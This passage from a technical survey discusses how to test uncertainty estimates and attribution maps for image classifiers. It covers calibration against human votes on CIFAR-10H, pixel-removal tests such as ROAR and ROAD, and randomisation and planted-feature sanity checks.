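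If the votes split evenly between cat and dog and the network assigns 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog, the regret is 0.51. If the network also assigns 0.5 to each, the regret is zero, however ambiguous the picture is. An epistemic estimate should therefore be high where regret is high. This is a more direct test than detecting foreign images, and the weak correlation reported earlier between the two kinds of ranking shows that one can't replace the other. The drawback of this test is that it treats every voting mistake as something the network should have predicted.

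*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a test that needs no human votes. It replaces between 10% and 50% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, which raises aleatoric uncertainty by a known cause, and measures how much the epistemic estimate rises. Even an ideal estimate would rise slightly, because random labels also leave the network with fewer useful examples to learn from.

### Higher-order calibration

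Ahdritz and colleagues propose a condition under which the split would be correct on average. In their example, a model predicts a 50% chance that a cast is needed for each X-ray in a group. Every X-ray might be ambiguous, with doctors evenly divided on each one. Or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't, with the model unable to tell which is which. The model is calibrated in both cases because half the X-rays are labeled "cast".

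The tester can distinguish the scenarios by having a second doctor label each scan. The two labels differ half the time if every scan is ambiguous, and never if every scan is clear. With only one label per scan, the tester could not distinguish them, even with more scans.

A higher-order calibrated model predicts a mixture of label distributions for each image, and this mixture must match the actual mixture across all images that get the same prediction. In the ambiguous scenario, the right mixture is 50% for every scan, and in the clear scenario it is 100% for half of the scans and 0% for the rest. When the mixtures match, the aleatoric part of the entropy formula equals the true average ambiguity of those images, and the epistemic part measures how much their true distributions vary.

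With $k$ labels per image, a tester can check an approximate version of the condition. Two labels are enough for some measures of ambiguity. If a scan has probability $p$ of the label "cast", two independent labels differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so half the share of differing pairs estimates the group's average of $p(1-p)$. Entropy needs more labels. When people are evenly split, two labels agree half the time, and the entropy computed from an agreeing pair is zero, so the average over pairs is 0.35 instead of the true 0.69.

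For the experiment on CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a ResNet on 45,000 ordinary training images with one label each.
2. They sorted the CIFAR-10H images into up to 100 groups by predicted class and by confidence, in ten slices.
3. On half of the images, they recorded the mixture of vote distributions in each group, using $k$ votes per image.
4. On the other half, they compared each group's predicted average entropy with the actual average.

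The error shrank as $k$ grew, and using more than two votes clearly helped. The images with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects at odd angles or in tight crops, which people recognised easily. The images with the largest aleatoric share were mostly of poor quality, and people disagreed about them.

The guarantee covers only group averages. In this experiment, a clear photograph and a blurred one get the same aleatoric estimate if they fall into the same group. Wider groups contain more varied images, which raises the epistemic part even though the network is the same. The method also requires several labels per image, which most datasets don't have.

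### Calibration when people disagree

Votes can also serve as the standard for a network's confidence. Under this standard, its confidence in "cat" should match the chance that a random participant would say "cat". Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet, to accuracies of 97.3% and 98.1%. They used 5,000 CIFAR-10H images to fit confidence corrections and the other 5,000 to test them. In each test run, they drew one label at random from each image's votes and computed the ECE, then averaged the results over 100 draws.

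The table compares corrections fitted to each image's most common vote with corrections fitted to all of its votes. Dirichlet calibration is a flexible method that recombines all ten logits. It fits 110 numbers, while temperature scaling fits one.

| Correction | Fitted to | ECE, ResNet-50 | ECE, Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.97% | 4.99% |
| Temperature scaling | Majority vote | 4.29% | 4.48% |
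| Dirichlet calibration | Majority vote | 4.46% | 4.70% |
| Temperature scaling | One random vote per image | 1.45% | 0.81% |
| Temperature scaling | All votes | 1.51% | 0.85% |
| Dirichlet calibration | All votes | 1.25% | 0.72% |

Changing the labels helped far more than changing the method. The flexible correction did slightly worse than a single temperature when both used majority votes. A perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of roughly 0.6% on 5,000 test images by chance alone, so the small differences between the last three rows mean little for the Vision Transformer.

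Fitting the temperature to majority votes leaves a network overconfident because it discards the minority votes. Suppose 70% of the votes for an image are for cat and 30% are for dog. The majority label is "cat", so raising the network's confidence in cat from 0.7 to 0.95 cuts the log loss from 0.36 to 0.05, and raising it to 1 would cut the loss further. Measured against all the votes, the same change raises the log loss from 0.61 to 0.93, and the best confidence is 0.7. With majority labels, every disputed image on which the network is already too confident therefore pulls the fitted temperature down. For the ResNet-50, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority votes and 3.18 with all the votes. One random vote per image works almost as well as 51 because, over many images, minority votes still appear in the right proportion.

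A model can score better on an ordinary calibration test while its calibration against the true label distribution gets worse. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which one of three clusters had labels split 70/30. Temperature scaling on majority labels cut the ECE measured against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against the true label distribution from 6.26% to 9.64%.

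Whether 4.29% is a fault in a CIFAR-10 network depends on what its confidence is supposed to represent. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) classes CIFAR-10H as an objective task, and the animal in a blurred photograph was either a cat or a dog. A network that recognises the animal better than most people do can justifiably be more confident than the votes suggest. If 2% of clicks were accidental, those alone would account for almost half of the 4.29 points. The votes are a better standard when the aim is to predict human answers, or when experts disagree and no better answer exists.

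ECE also ignores how the votes split among the other nine classes, so *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) compares the full distributions instead. Log loss against the votes does this, and on CIFAR-10H it can't fall below the votes' mean entropy of about 0.17. Tao and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a log loss of 0.69 uncorrected, 0.36 with a temperature fitted to majority votes and 0.27 with Dirichlet calibration fitted to all votes.

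In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) use a different reference point, the log loss of 0.55 from using one group of people's votes to predict another group's. They treat this as the best score a model could be expected to reach, but both corrected ResNet-50s beat it. A likely reason is that a small group often gives a class no votes, and log loss penalises that heavily when someone in the other group chooses that class.

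## Testing attribution maps by removing pixels

Attribution maps have no labels to check them against, so most tests of them rely on the classifier itself. The tester removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and records how the classifier's output changes. If the map is faithful, removing the highest-ranked pixels should damage the prediction quickly, and removing the lowest-ranked ones should hardly affect it. Every pixel in an image must have some value, so removing a pixel means replacing its value, and the choice of replacement can determine which map scores best.

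### Deletion and insertion on one image

Take the cat photograph from the first section, which the network labels "cat" with a probability of 0.65. The tester draws a deletion curve as follows:

1. Rank the 1,024 pixels by their scores in the map.
2. Paint over the 256 highest-ranked pixels with a fixed colour, such as black or the average colour of the dataset.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the probability of "cat".
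4. Repeat with 512, 768 and all 1,024 pixels painted over.

An insertion curve starts from the fully painted image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The table gives invented values for both.

| Pixels removed or restored | 0 | 256 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: probability of "cat" | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Insertion: probability of "cat" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

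The score is the area under the curve formed by joining the points with straight lines. Each of the four segments covers a quarter of the image, and its average height is the mean of its two end points. The deletion area is 0.25 × (0.475 + 0.225 + 0.125 + 0.10) = 0.23, where lower is better. The insertion area is 0.25 × (0.30 + 0.55 + 0.65 + 0.675) = 0.54, where higher is better. Some papers report only the difference, here 0.31. The insertion curve peaks above 0.65 because, in this example, the 256 lowest-ranked pixels are evidence against "cat".

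The areas depend on details unrelated to the map. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) defines them as the average of the recorded probabilities, which would give 0.26 for deletion instead of 0.23. Changing the network's temperature also changes both areas, because the curves consist of probabilities. Two maps are therefore comparable only on the same network, with the same levels, formula and paint.

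Deletion removes the most relevant pixels first (MoRF). Insertion restores the most relevant pixels first. If both use the same paint for missing pixels, the insertion curve is the curve for removing the least relevant pixels first (LeRF), read backwards. For example, restoring the top 256 of an image's 1,024 pixels gives the same picture as removing the bottom 768. The names are not always reliable. The deletion formula printed in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) keeps the highest-ranked pixels, so with a single paint it gives the same information as insertion.

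### Lost evidence or a strange picture

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the probability of "cat" can also fall because the painted image looks unlike anything in the training data. This problem matters a great deal on CIFAR-10.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested a ResNet-18 that classified 84.5% of the intact test images correctly. They ranked pixels with Integrated Gradients, smoothed by SmoothGrad, and measured accuracy over the whole test set instead of one image's probability. Accuracy fell to 57.6% when they replaced the less relevant half of each image with the average colour, but only to 81.0% when they filled the same pixels with a blend of their neighbours. Most of the larger drop therefore came from using the average colour, not from important evidence that the map had missed.

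### Remove and retrain

ROAR, which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses this problem by training a new network on painted images, so that they no longer look strange to it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Compute its attribution map for every training and test image.
3. Paint over a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, such as 50%, in all of them.
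4. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A large drop in accuracy supports the map, because it suggests that the removed pixels held the information about the class. Retraining can make the drop much smaller. When Rong and colleagues painted over the more relevant half of each image, the original network classified only 14.7% of the test images correctly, while newly trained networks classified 75.0% correctly.

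Retraining takes a lot of compute. Rong and colleagues compared eight attribution methods at seven levels of removal, in both orders and with five runs each, which requires training 560 networks for a single fill rule.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. In the earlier example, the network recognises ships by the water around them, so a faithful map marks the water. After the tester removes the water, the new network can learn to recognise the hull, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The map then gets a poor score even though it was right about the original network. ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the images, which is the same as measuring faithfulness only if the old and new networks rely on similar features.

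### How the mask gives away the class

Rong and colleagues found a second problem with ROAR. The new network can learn to predict the class from the shape of the painted area, whatever the remaining pixels show.

In their example, images fall into two classes, depending on whether an object is on the left or right. A good map marks the object, which the tester then paints over. Every image now has a painted patch on the side where the object was, so the new network can classify them all correctly. Because accuracy hasn't dropped, the good map gets the worst possible score.

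Mutual information makes the argument precise. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels the tester removed, and $x'$ the image after filling. The mutual information $I(x';C)$ is the number of bits by which the image reduces uncertainty about the class. More bits nearly always allow higher accuracy. With two equally common classes, for instance, 0.5 bits put the best achievable accuracy somewhere between 75% and 89%. Rong and colleagues break this quantity down as follows:

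$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{test outcome}} = \underbrace{I(C;x' \mid M)}_{\text{pixel information}} + \underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C;M \mid x')}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

The filled image and the mask together give some total information about the class, and the identity comes from adding up that total in two orders, starting with either the mask or the image. The pixel information is what the filled image adds when the mask is already known, and is the part the test should measure. The mask information is what the mask gives on its own. The mitigator is what the mask adds when the filled image is already known.

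In the example with the object on the left or right, the class carries 1 bit of information. Removing the object leaves no information about the class in the remaining pixels, but the mask alone reveals the whole bit. If the fill is a recognisable colour, anyone can read the mask from the image, so the mitigator is 0 and the outcome is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, or 100% accuracy. If the fill hides the mask completely, the image reveals nothing about the class. Learning the mask would then add a full bit, so the mitigator is 1 and the outcome is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, or 50% accuracy. This is the right result for a map that found all the evidence.

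Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without the images. With masks from smoothed Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for full images. The masks can contain this much information because they come from a network that had processed the whole image. A small three-layer network also learned to identify the pixels filled with the average colour with almost no mistakes, so the mitigator must be close to zero.

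In the LeRF order, high accuracy counts as good, so the leak raises a map's score instead of lowering it. A useless map that ranks pixels for removal from the top for one class and from the bottom for the other would get a perfect LeRF score after retraining. This probably explains why, among four versions of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the smoothed one was the worst in the MoRF order and the best in the LeRF order when removed pixels were filled with the average colour.

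### Filling pixels from their neighbours

ROAD, Rong and colleagues' alternative, hides the mask by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of the eight pixels around it:

$$x_p = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q \in D(p)} x_q + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{q \in E(p)} x_q$$

Here $D(p)$ contains the four direct neighbours of pixel $p$, and $E(p)$ contains the four diagonal ones. Direct neighbours get twice the weight of diagonal ones, and the eight weights sum to 1. On CIFAR-10, a pixel's brightness has a correlation of 0.89 with a direct neighbour's and 0.82 with a diagonal neighbour's, so the weighted average is usually a good estimate of the pixel's value.

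When two removed pixels are adjacent, each appears in the other's equation, and the program solves the equations together. Suppose the known neighbours contribute 0.50 to pixel $a$ and 0.40 to pixel $b$. Then $a = 0.50 + b/6$ and $b = 0.40 + a/6$, which gives $a = 0.58$ and $b = 0.50$. An image with half its pixels missing gives 512 equations per colour, which a computer solves quickly because each involves only a few unknowns. The program then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels as exact averages.

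The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing half the pixels according to smoothed Integrated Gradients.

| Half removed | Fill | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant | Average colour | 14.7% | 75.0% |
| Most relevant | Neighbours | 45.6% | 67.5% |
| Least relevant | Average colour | 57.6% | 81.3% |
| Least relevant | Neighbours | 81.0% | 81.3% |

The retrained networks in the first two rows received the same original pixels, but accuracy was 7.5 points higher when the removed pixels were filled with the average colour. Most of this difference probably comes from the networks using the mask itself to predict the class.

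Rong and colleagues then ranked eight methods under each version of the test. The methods were Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, each used alone and with each of three ways of combining maps from noisy copies of the image. The next table shows the correlations between the rankings.

| Rankings compared | Average colour | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
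| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, the two removal orders gave unrelated rankings, so a researcher could have made many different methods look best by choosing the order. When the pixels were filled from their neighbours, the two rankings agreed moderately, and smoothed Integrated Gradients now came first among the four versions of Integrated Gradients in both. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings, so Rong and colleagues drop it. ROAD uses neighbour-filled images to test the original network, which is the one the map is supposed to explain. It takes 33 seconds per attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

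### What ROAD leaves unsolved

When many pixels are missing, neighbour-filled images still differ from those the original network was trained on. With the 10% most relevant pixels removed, its accuracy was 67.7%, close to the retrained networks' 69.7%. The gap was 22 points with 50% removed and 36 points with 90% removed. The first part of a ROAD curve is therefore the most trustworthy, and an average over all removal levels gives the later parts too much weight.

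Hiding the mask better doesn't always make the removal orders agree. Rong and colleagues also tried a generative network, which fills in the missing pixels with plausible content. It hid the mask best, but the correlation between the MoRF and LeRF rankings was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. The generated content may explain this, since in one image it added new patterns to a dog's coat. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute all of the earlier disagreement to the leak.

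The improvement also carried over only partly to larger images. On Food-101, a set of high-resolution photographs of dishes, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.81 in both orders, so skipping retraining is still a reasonable way to save time. But ROAD's MoRF and LeRF rankings had a correlation of −0.03, worse than the 0.32 with the average colour. Rong and colleagues note that the curves on Food-101 were often so close that small differences changed the ranking. They also say perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and less good at finding relevant ones. That is a fair point, but it means a paper should report both orders.

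If a map picks out isolated pixels, the neighbour rule restores nearly their original values and removes very little evidence. Replacing the same number of pixels in a compact patch removes much more. ROAD may therefore favour smooth maps in the MoRF order, whether or not they are more faithful, which could explain some of the good results of smoothed Integrated Gradients. A random map with equally compact patches would be a suitable control.

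ROAD has become a common choice in recent work. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) uses it instead of insertion and deletion, which produce unnatural images, and ROAR, which needs retraining. The method looks for groups of pixels that jointly affect the output, and uses image segmentation to keep the groups compact. On bird photographs, the ROAD score for one network was 0.65 with segmentation and 0.59 without it. The scores may differ because compact groups explain the network better, or only because they are harder to fill in. Both scores cover only the removal of the most relevant pixels, so they don't show whether the method would also do well in the LeRF order.

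### Gradients in standard and adversarially trained networks

The plain gradient map rests on the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this with a variant of ROAR that compares the two ends of the ranking. They kept only the top $k$% of the pixel values in every image, set the rest to zero, trained a new network and measured its accuracy. Then they did the same with the bottom $k$%. The difference is the DiffROAR score:

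$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%\text{ kept}) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%\text{ kept})$$

A random map scores zero on average. A negative score means that the values with the smallest gradients are more useful for classification than those with the largest.

For ordinary ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, the score was negative whenever Shah and colleagues kept less than 40% of the values. For adversarially trained networks, it was clearly positive and rose with the size of the adversarial changes used in training. The same kind of map can be informative for one network and misleading for another, so a test result applies to a method and a network together. On images of house numbers, however, simpler networks without convolutional layers had positive scores even with standard training.

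Shah and colleagues set the removed values to zero, and a fixed fill like this reveals the mask. At 50%, the leak should largely cancel out, because each network is given exactly the values removed for the other, so the two masks contain the same information. At 10% or 20%, where the scores were negative, the masks can contain different information. For example, the mask of the smallest gradients might outline a patch of empty sky and so reveal that the image shows an airplane. The negative scores could therefore be partly an artefact of the leak.

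The second experiment doesn't have this weakness, because Shah and colleagues designed the dataset so that they knew which part of each image determines the class. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other always contains the same kind of square pattern, which is unrelated to the class. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern left nearly every prediction unchanged. Even so, the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

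Shah and colleagues explain this by what they call feature leakage, in which a gradient map also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. This is separate from the leak through the mask in ROAR. To test the idea, they made a version of the dataset in which the digit is always at the top. The gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted only the top block.

They also studied a simplified dataset in which the signal appears in one of several positions and the others contain only noise. They proved that, for an idealised network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, there is a best-separating solution whose gradient has the same size at every possible signal position and is zero at the noise positions. The gradient therefore shows where the signal could be, but not where it is in a particular image. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

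CIFAR-10 objects also vary in position, so feature leakage is a plausible reason for the poor scores there. But the BlockMNIST result doesn't prove that the gradients are wrong. When Shah and colleagues blanked out the square pattern, they checked the predicted class but not the logit. A small change to the pattern may move the logit, as the gradient indicates, without moving it enough to change the predicted class.

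### A new method and an old fill rule

Papers still report ROAR scores with fixed fills. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changes the path along which Integrated Gradients adds up gradients. The standard path fades in the whole image at once. The new method splits each colour channel into components, at most 32 for a CIFAR-10 image, and fades in the strongest first, so broad shapes appear before fine detail. The attributions still sum to the change in the output.

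In Kim and colleagues' ROAR test on CIFAR-10, the new method had the lowest accuracy curve of the methods compared, at about 30% with half the pixels removed. But they replaced the removed pixels with mean values, a technique that Rong and colleagues had shown four years earlier to leak information.

The leak can't by itself explain an accuracy as low as 30%, since information from the mask raises accuracy. The new method must have removed a lot of evidence while leaving masks that revealed fairly little. But the leak does put the comparison with the other methods in doubt. Another method may have removed just as much evidence and still have a higher accuracy curve because its masks revealed more. Rong and colleagues' retrained networks were about 75% accurate at the same level of removal, using a different method and set-up, so ROAR figures from separate papers are not comparable.

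Kim and colleagues ran ROAD only on ImageNet, where the new method had the best difference between the LeRF and MoRF scores on all three networks. On ResNet-18, for example, it scored 0.267, compared with 0.252 for the runner-up, which moves from a blurred image to a sharp one. In the MoRF order alone, the runner-up was slightly better on two of the three networks. Kim and colleagues also leave the fill rule unclear. They call it a "fixed imputer", and "fixed" is Rong and colleagues' word for a constant colour, but they also mention random noise, which belongs to the neighbour rule. A ROAD test with neighbour filling on CIFAR-10 would settle the question and take about half a minute per method.

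Changing the fill doesn't always change the ranking. Møller and colleagues computed the insertion score minus the deletion score on ImageNet for a ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, using three fills.

| Method | Black | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.429 |
| RISE | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.266 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.138 |

RISE hides random parts of the image many times and scores each pixel by the average output when it was visible. Ra-NEM is Møller and colleagues' own method. The three methods rank in the same order in every column, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.20 with black fill to 0.06 with blur. The large gaps between these methods make them easy to rank. The CIFAR-10 methods whose order changed with the fill were much more alike, as a new method and its closest rivals usually are.

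### High scores by another route

Ra-NEM has an advantage in this comparison because it trains a second network to produce maps with high insertion scores, using the same three fills as the test. High scores therefore don't establish whether its maps still explain the original prediction.

For each image, Zhang and McMillan searched directly for the pixels that would maximise the class score when 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the image was visible. They required each selection to contain the smaller ones, so that averaging the five gave a single ranking. On ImageNet, the resulting maps had an insertion score of 0.849 for a ResNet-50, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method, but they looked like scattered fragments.

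Two checks suggest that these scores are misleading. In the first, Zhang and McMillan started from a completely black image, which contains no evidence for any class. The search still made networks predict the requested class for 93% to 100% of the targets. Networks can evidently predict a class from the pattern of visible and hidden pixels alone, so a high insertion score doesn't prove that the evidence came from the photograph.

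The second check looks inside the network, at the channels of a late layer, each of which records where one kind of pattern occurs:

1. Run the network on the intact image and find the channel whose removal lowers the predicted class's probability the most.
2. Switch it off and repeat with the remaining channels until the probability has halved.
3. Compute the map's insertion score again with all these channels switched off.
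4. Divide the result by the original insertion score.

A low ratio means that the score depends on the channels behind the original prediction. On two networks, the ratio was between 0.36 and 0.46 for ordinary methods, but 0.79 and 0.82 for the maps from the direct search. Switching off the same number of random channels barely lowered the score for any method. The pixels left visible by the direct-search maps therefore led the network to the same answer largely through other channels, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting.

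A deletion test would have given some warning. On ImageNet, the maps with the best insertion scores had the worst deletion scores, 0.207 on the ResNet-50 compared with at most 0.149 for existing methods. The pixels the search found were enough to produce the answer, but removing them from the intact image affected the prediction relatively little.

Zhang and McMillan also limited rerouting by blocking any search step that would push a value inside the network further from its value on the intact image. In the strictest version, the black image produced the requested class in only 0.1% of cases, and the channel ratio fell to 0.42 on the ResNet-50. The insertion score also fell, from 0.849 to 0.590, so about nine tenths of the lead over the best existing method had depended on the blocked steps.

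The channel check can't show that a single map is faithful. Hiding part of an image always changes the values inside the network somewhat, and no threshold separates harmless changes from harmful ones. Zhang and McMillan used ImageNet and bird photographs with black, blurred and plain-coloured fills. They suggest that ROAD's neighbour filling might leave less room for rerouting, but they did not test this. On CIFAR-10, the check would take little compute, since the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 has only 512 channels.

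## Testing attribution maps against randomised models and planted features

Pixel-removal tests alter the image and leave the network unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead kept the image, destroyed what the network had learned and checked whether the attribution map changed. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining anything the network learned.

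### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

The weight test starts with a trained network and works backwards from the output:

1. Compute the map for an image.
2. Replace the final layer's weights with random numbers, compute the map again and measure how similar it is to the original.
3. Scramble the layer below as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.

The label test compares two networks with the same architecture, one trained on the correct labels and one on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained the second network until it had memorised more than 95% of its training labels, although it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared the two networks' maps for the same test images.

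Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed the weight test, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was scrambled. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several layers of the model, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map, and the absolute values of the old and new maps had similar rankings. When they compared the signed values instead, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began.

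*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to an earlier version of the paper, gives part of the explanation. About 80% of a handwritten-digit image is black, and with a black baseline Integrated Gradients gives those pixels zero attribution. If two maps of absolute values are zero at the same 80% of pixels and otherwise unrelated, their rank correlation is still 0.98. Leaving out the black pixels lowered the measured correlation to about 0.4. The remaining correlation came from the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the formula, which multiplies every attribution by the pixel's brightness, whatever the network computes.

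The brightness factor also affects CIFAR-10 photographs, although they have few pure black pixels. When Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the factor in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, the similarity between maps from the original and scrambled networks fell by almost half. They recommend computing the map with and without the factor to see how much of the map's structure comes from the picture.

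### Why noisy maps score well

Many randomisation tests measure similarity with the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares two maps patch by patch. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to one factor in its formula:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose that scrambling the weights changes nothing meaningful, and that both maps have variance 1. Without noise, the covariance and the factor are both 1. If half of each map's variance is random speckle that differs between the two networks, both drop to about 0.5. The noise makes the map seem more sensitive to the scrambling, and a map of pure noise would score best. Gradient maps are speckled,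 so they have an advantage over smoother ones.

Scrambling from the top also leaves some of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, no later layer can, so a faithful map should ignore the grass both before and after scrambling. Strongly active channels tend to dominate the output of the layers that follow, even when those layers have random weights. If one group of channels is ten times as active as another of the same size, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%.

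Skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, add to the problem. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The ResNet-18 commonly used on CIFAR-10 has skip connections too, so a tester should check how much the logits changed before expecting the map to change.

Binder and colleagues also ran a pixel-removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, replacing the regions that each map ranked highest with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the opposite of the order in the weight test. Pixel removal also has faults, so this doesn't prove which order is right. Binder and colleagues conclude that similarity scores can show only whether scrambling affects the map at all, and can't be used to rank the methods that pass.

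Whether a map appears to change when a network is scrambled can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) compares maps from the SplitLRP method before and after scrambling the last three layers of a network. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the similarity of edge directions about 0.99, but SSIM was between 0.45 and 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM and reports the other two measures after scrambling every layer.

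### Revised randomisation tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised tests. One, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison and randomises the network layer by layer, starting from the first. On ImageNet, the averaging raised the SSIM of gradient maps and barely affected Guided Backpropagation, as the noise objection predicts. But the largest gap between methods on a ResNet-18 only shrank from 0.50 to 0.46.

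Efficient MPRT sorts a map's values into bins, computes the entropy of the resulting histogram and reports the relative rise after the model's parameters are fully randomised, so it needs no similarity measure. If the entropy goes from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A map of pure noise scores about zero, because it is equally disordered before and after. However, the histogram ignores where the values lie. If the highlighted region moved from a cat's ears to the carpet but the values stayed the same, the score would also be zero.

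Neither revision deals with the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that when a picture contains only one object, a random network may respond mainly to that object, just as a trained one does. The two maps then look alike even if the method works. To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the randomisation test because it highlighted only the espresso on the trained network but both pictures on a random one.

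Most CIFAR-10 images show one object, so failing a randomisation check on them is weaker evidence against a method than it seems. Passing is also weak evidence in its favour. Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

### Planting a cause

A planted feature, such as a coloured square that indicates the class, can show whether a map marks the right pixels, but only if the network uses that feature. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, examined an earlier dataset in which the background perfectly predicted whether the animal was a dog or a bird. A network could be highly accurate using either the animal or the background alone, so it was unclear which one a correct map should mark.

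Zhou and colleagues therefore weaken the link between image and label. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. At $r = 0.5$, the new label is independent of the original photograph. They then add a mark to the images with one of the new labels, so any network that clearly beats 50% accuracy on new images must be using the mark.

In one study, researchers trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of similar bird species, using five kinds of mark: blur, a brightness change, a colour shift, pixel noise or a watermark. In the 70 runs with test accuracy above 95%, a faithful map should put nearly all its weight in the marked region, but none of the five attribution methods did so consistently. The best was SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. On average, it put 69% of its weight in marked regions covering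 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map.

If only one class has a watermark, its absence is evidence for the other class, so a correct map may highlight the empty place where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region that any class's watermark could occupy. The methods often found a watermark that was present but missed the place where one was absent.

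### Weights set by hand

A trained network may use only part of a planted feature. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so an attribution map that ignored the centre would have been correct.

To know exactly what the network computes, Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand. Their network decides which of several colours covers the most pixels. For each colour, it computes

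$$\mathrm{ReLU}(I_R + I_G + I_B - 2),$$

where $I_R$ is 1 if the pixel has exactly the right amount of red and 0 otherwise, and $I_G$ and $I_B$ do the same for green and blue. The result is 1 only if all three match. Later layers add up the results, so the logit for orange is the number of orange pixels, and each of those pixels matters equally.

The table shows which maps passed, meaning they had an F1 score of at least 0.5. This score combines the share of the map's weight that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that the map marks.

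| Method | Condition | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Black baseline | No |
| Integrated Gradients | True background colour as baseline | Yes |
| LIME | Patches from an older segmentation program | No |
| LIME | Patches from SAM, a recent segmentation model | Yes |
| DeepSHAP | Ignoring signs | Yes |
| DeepSHAP | Positive or negative pixels alone | No |
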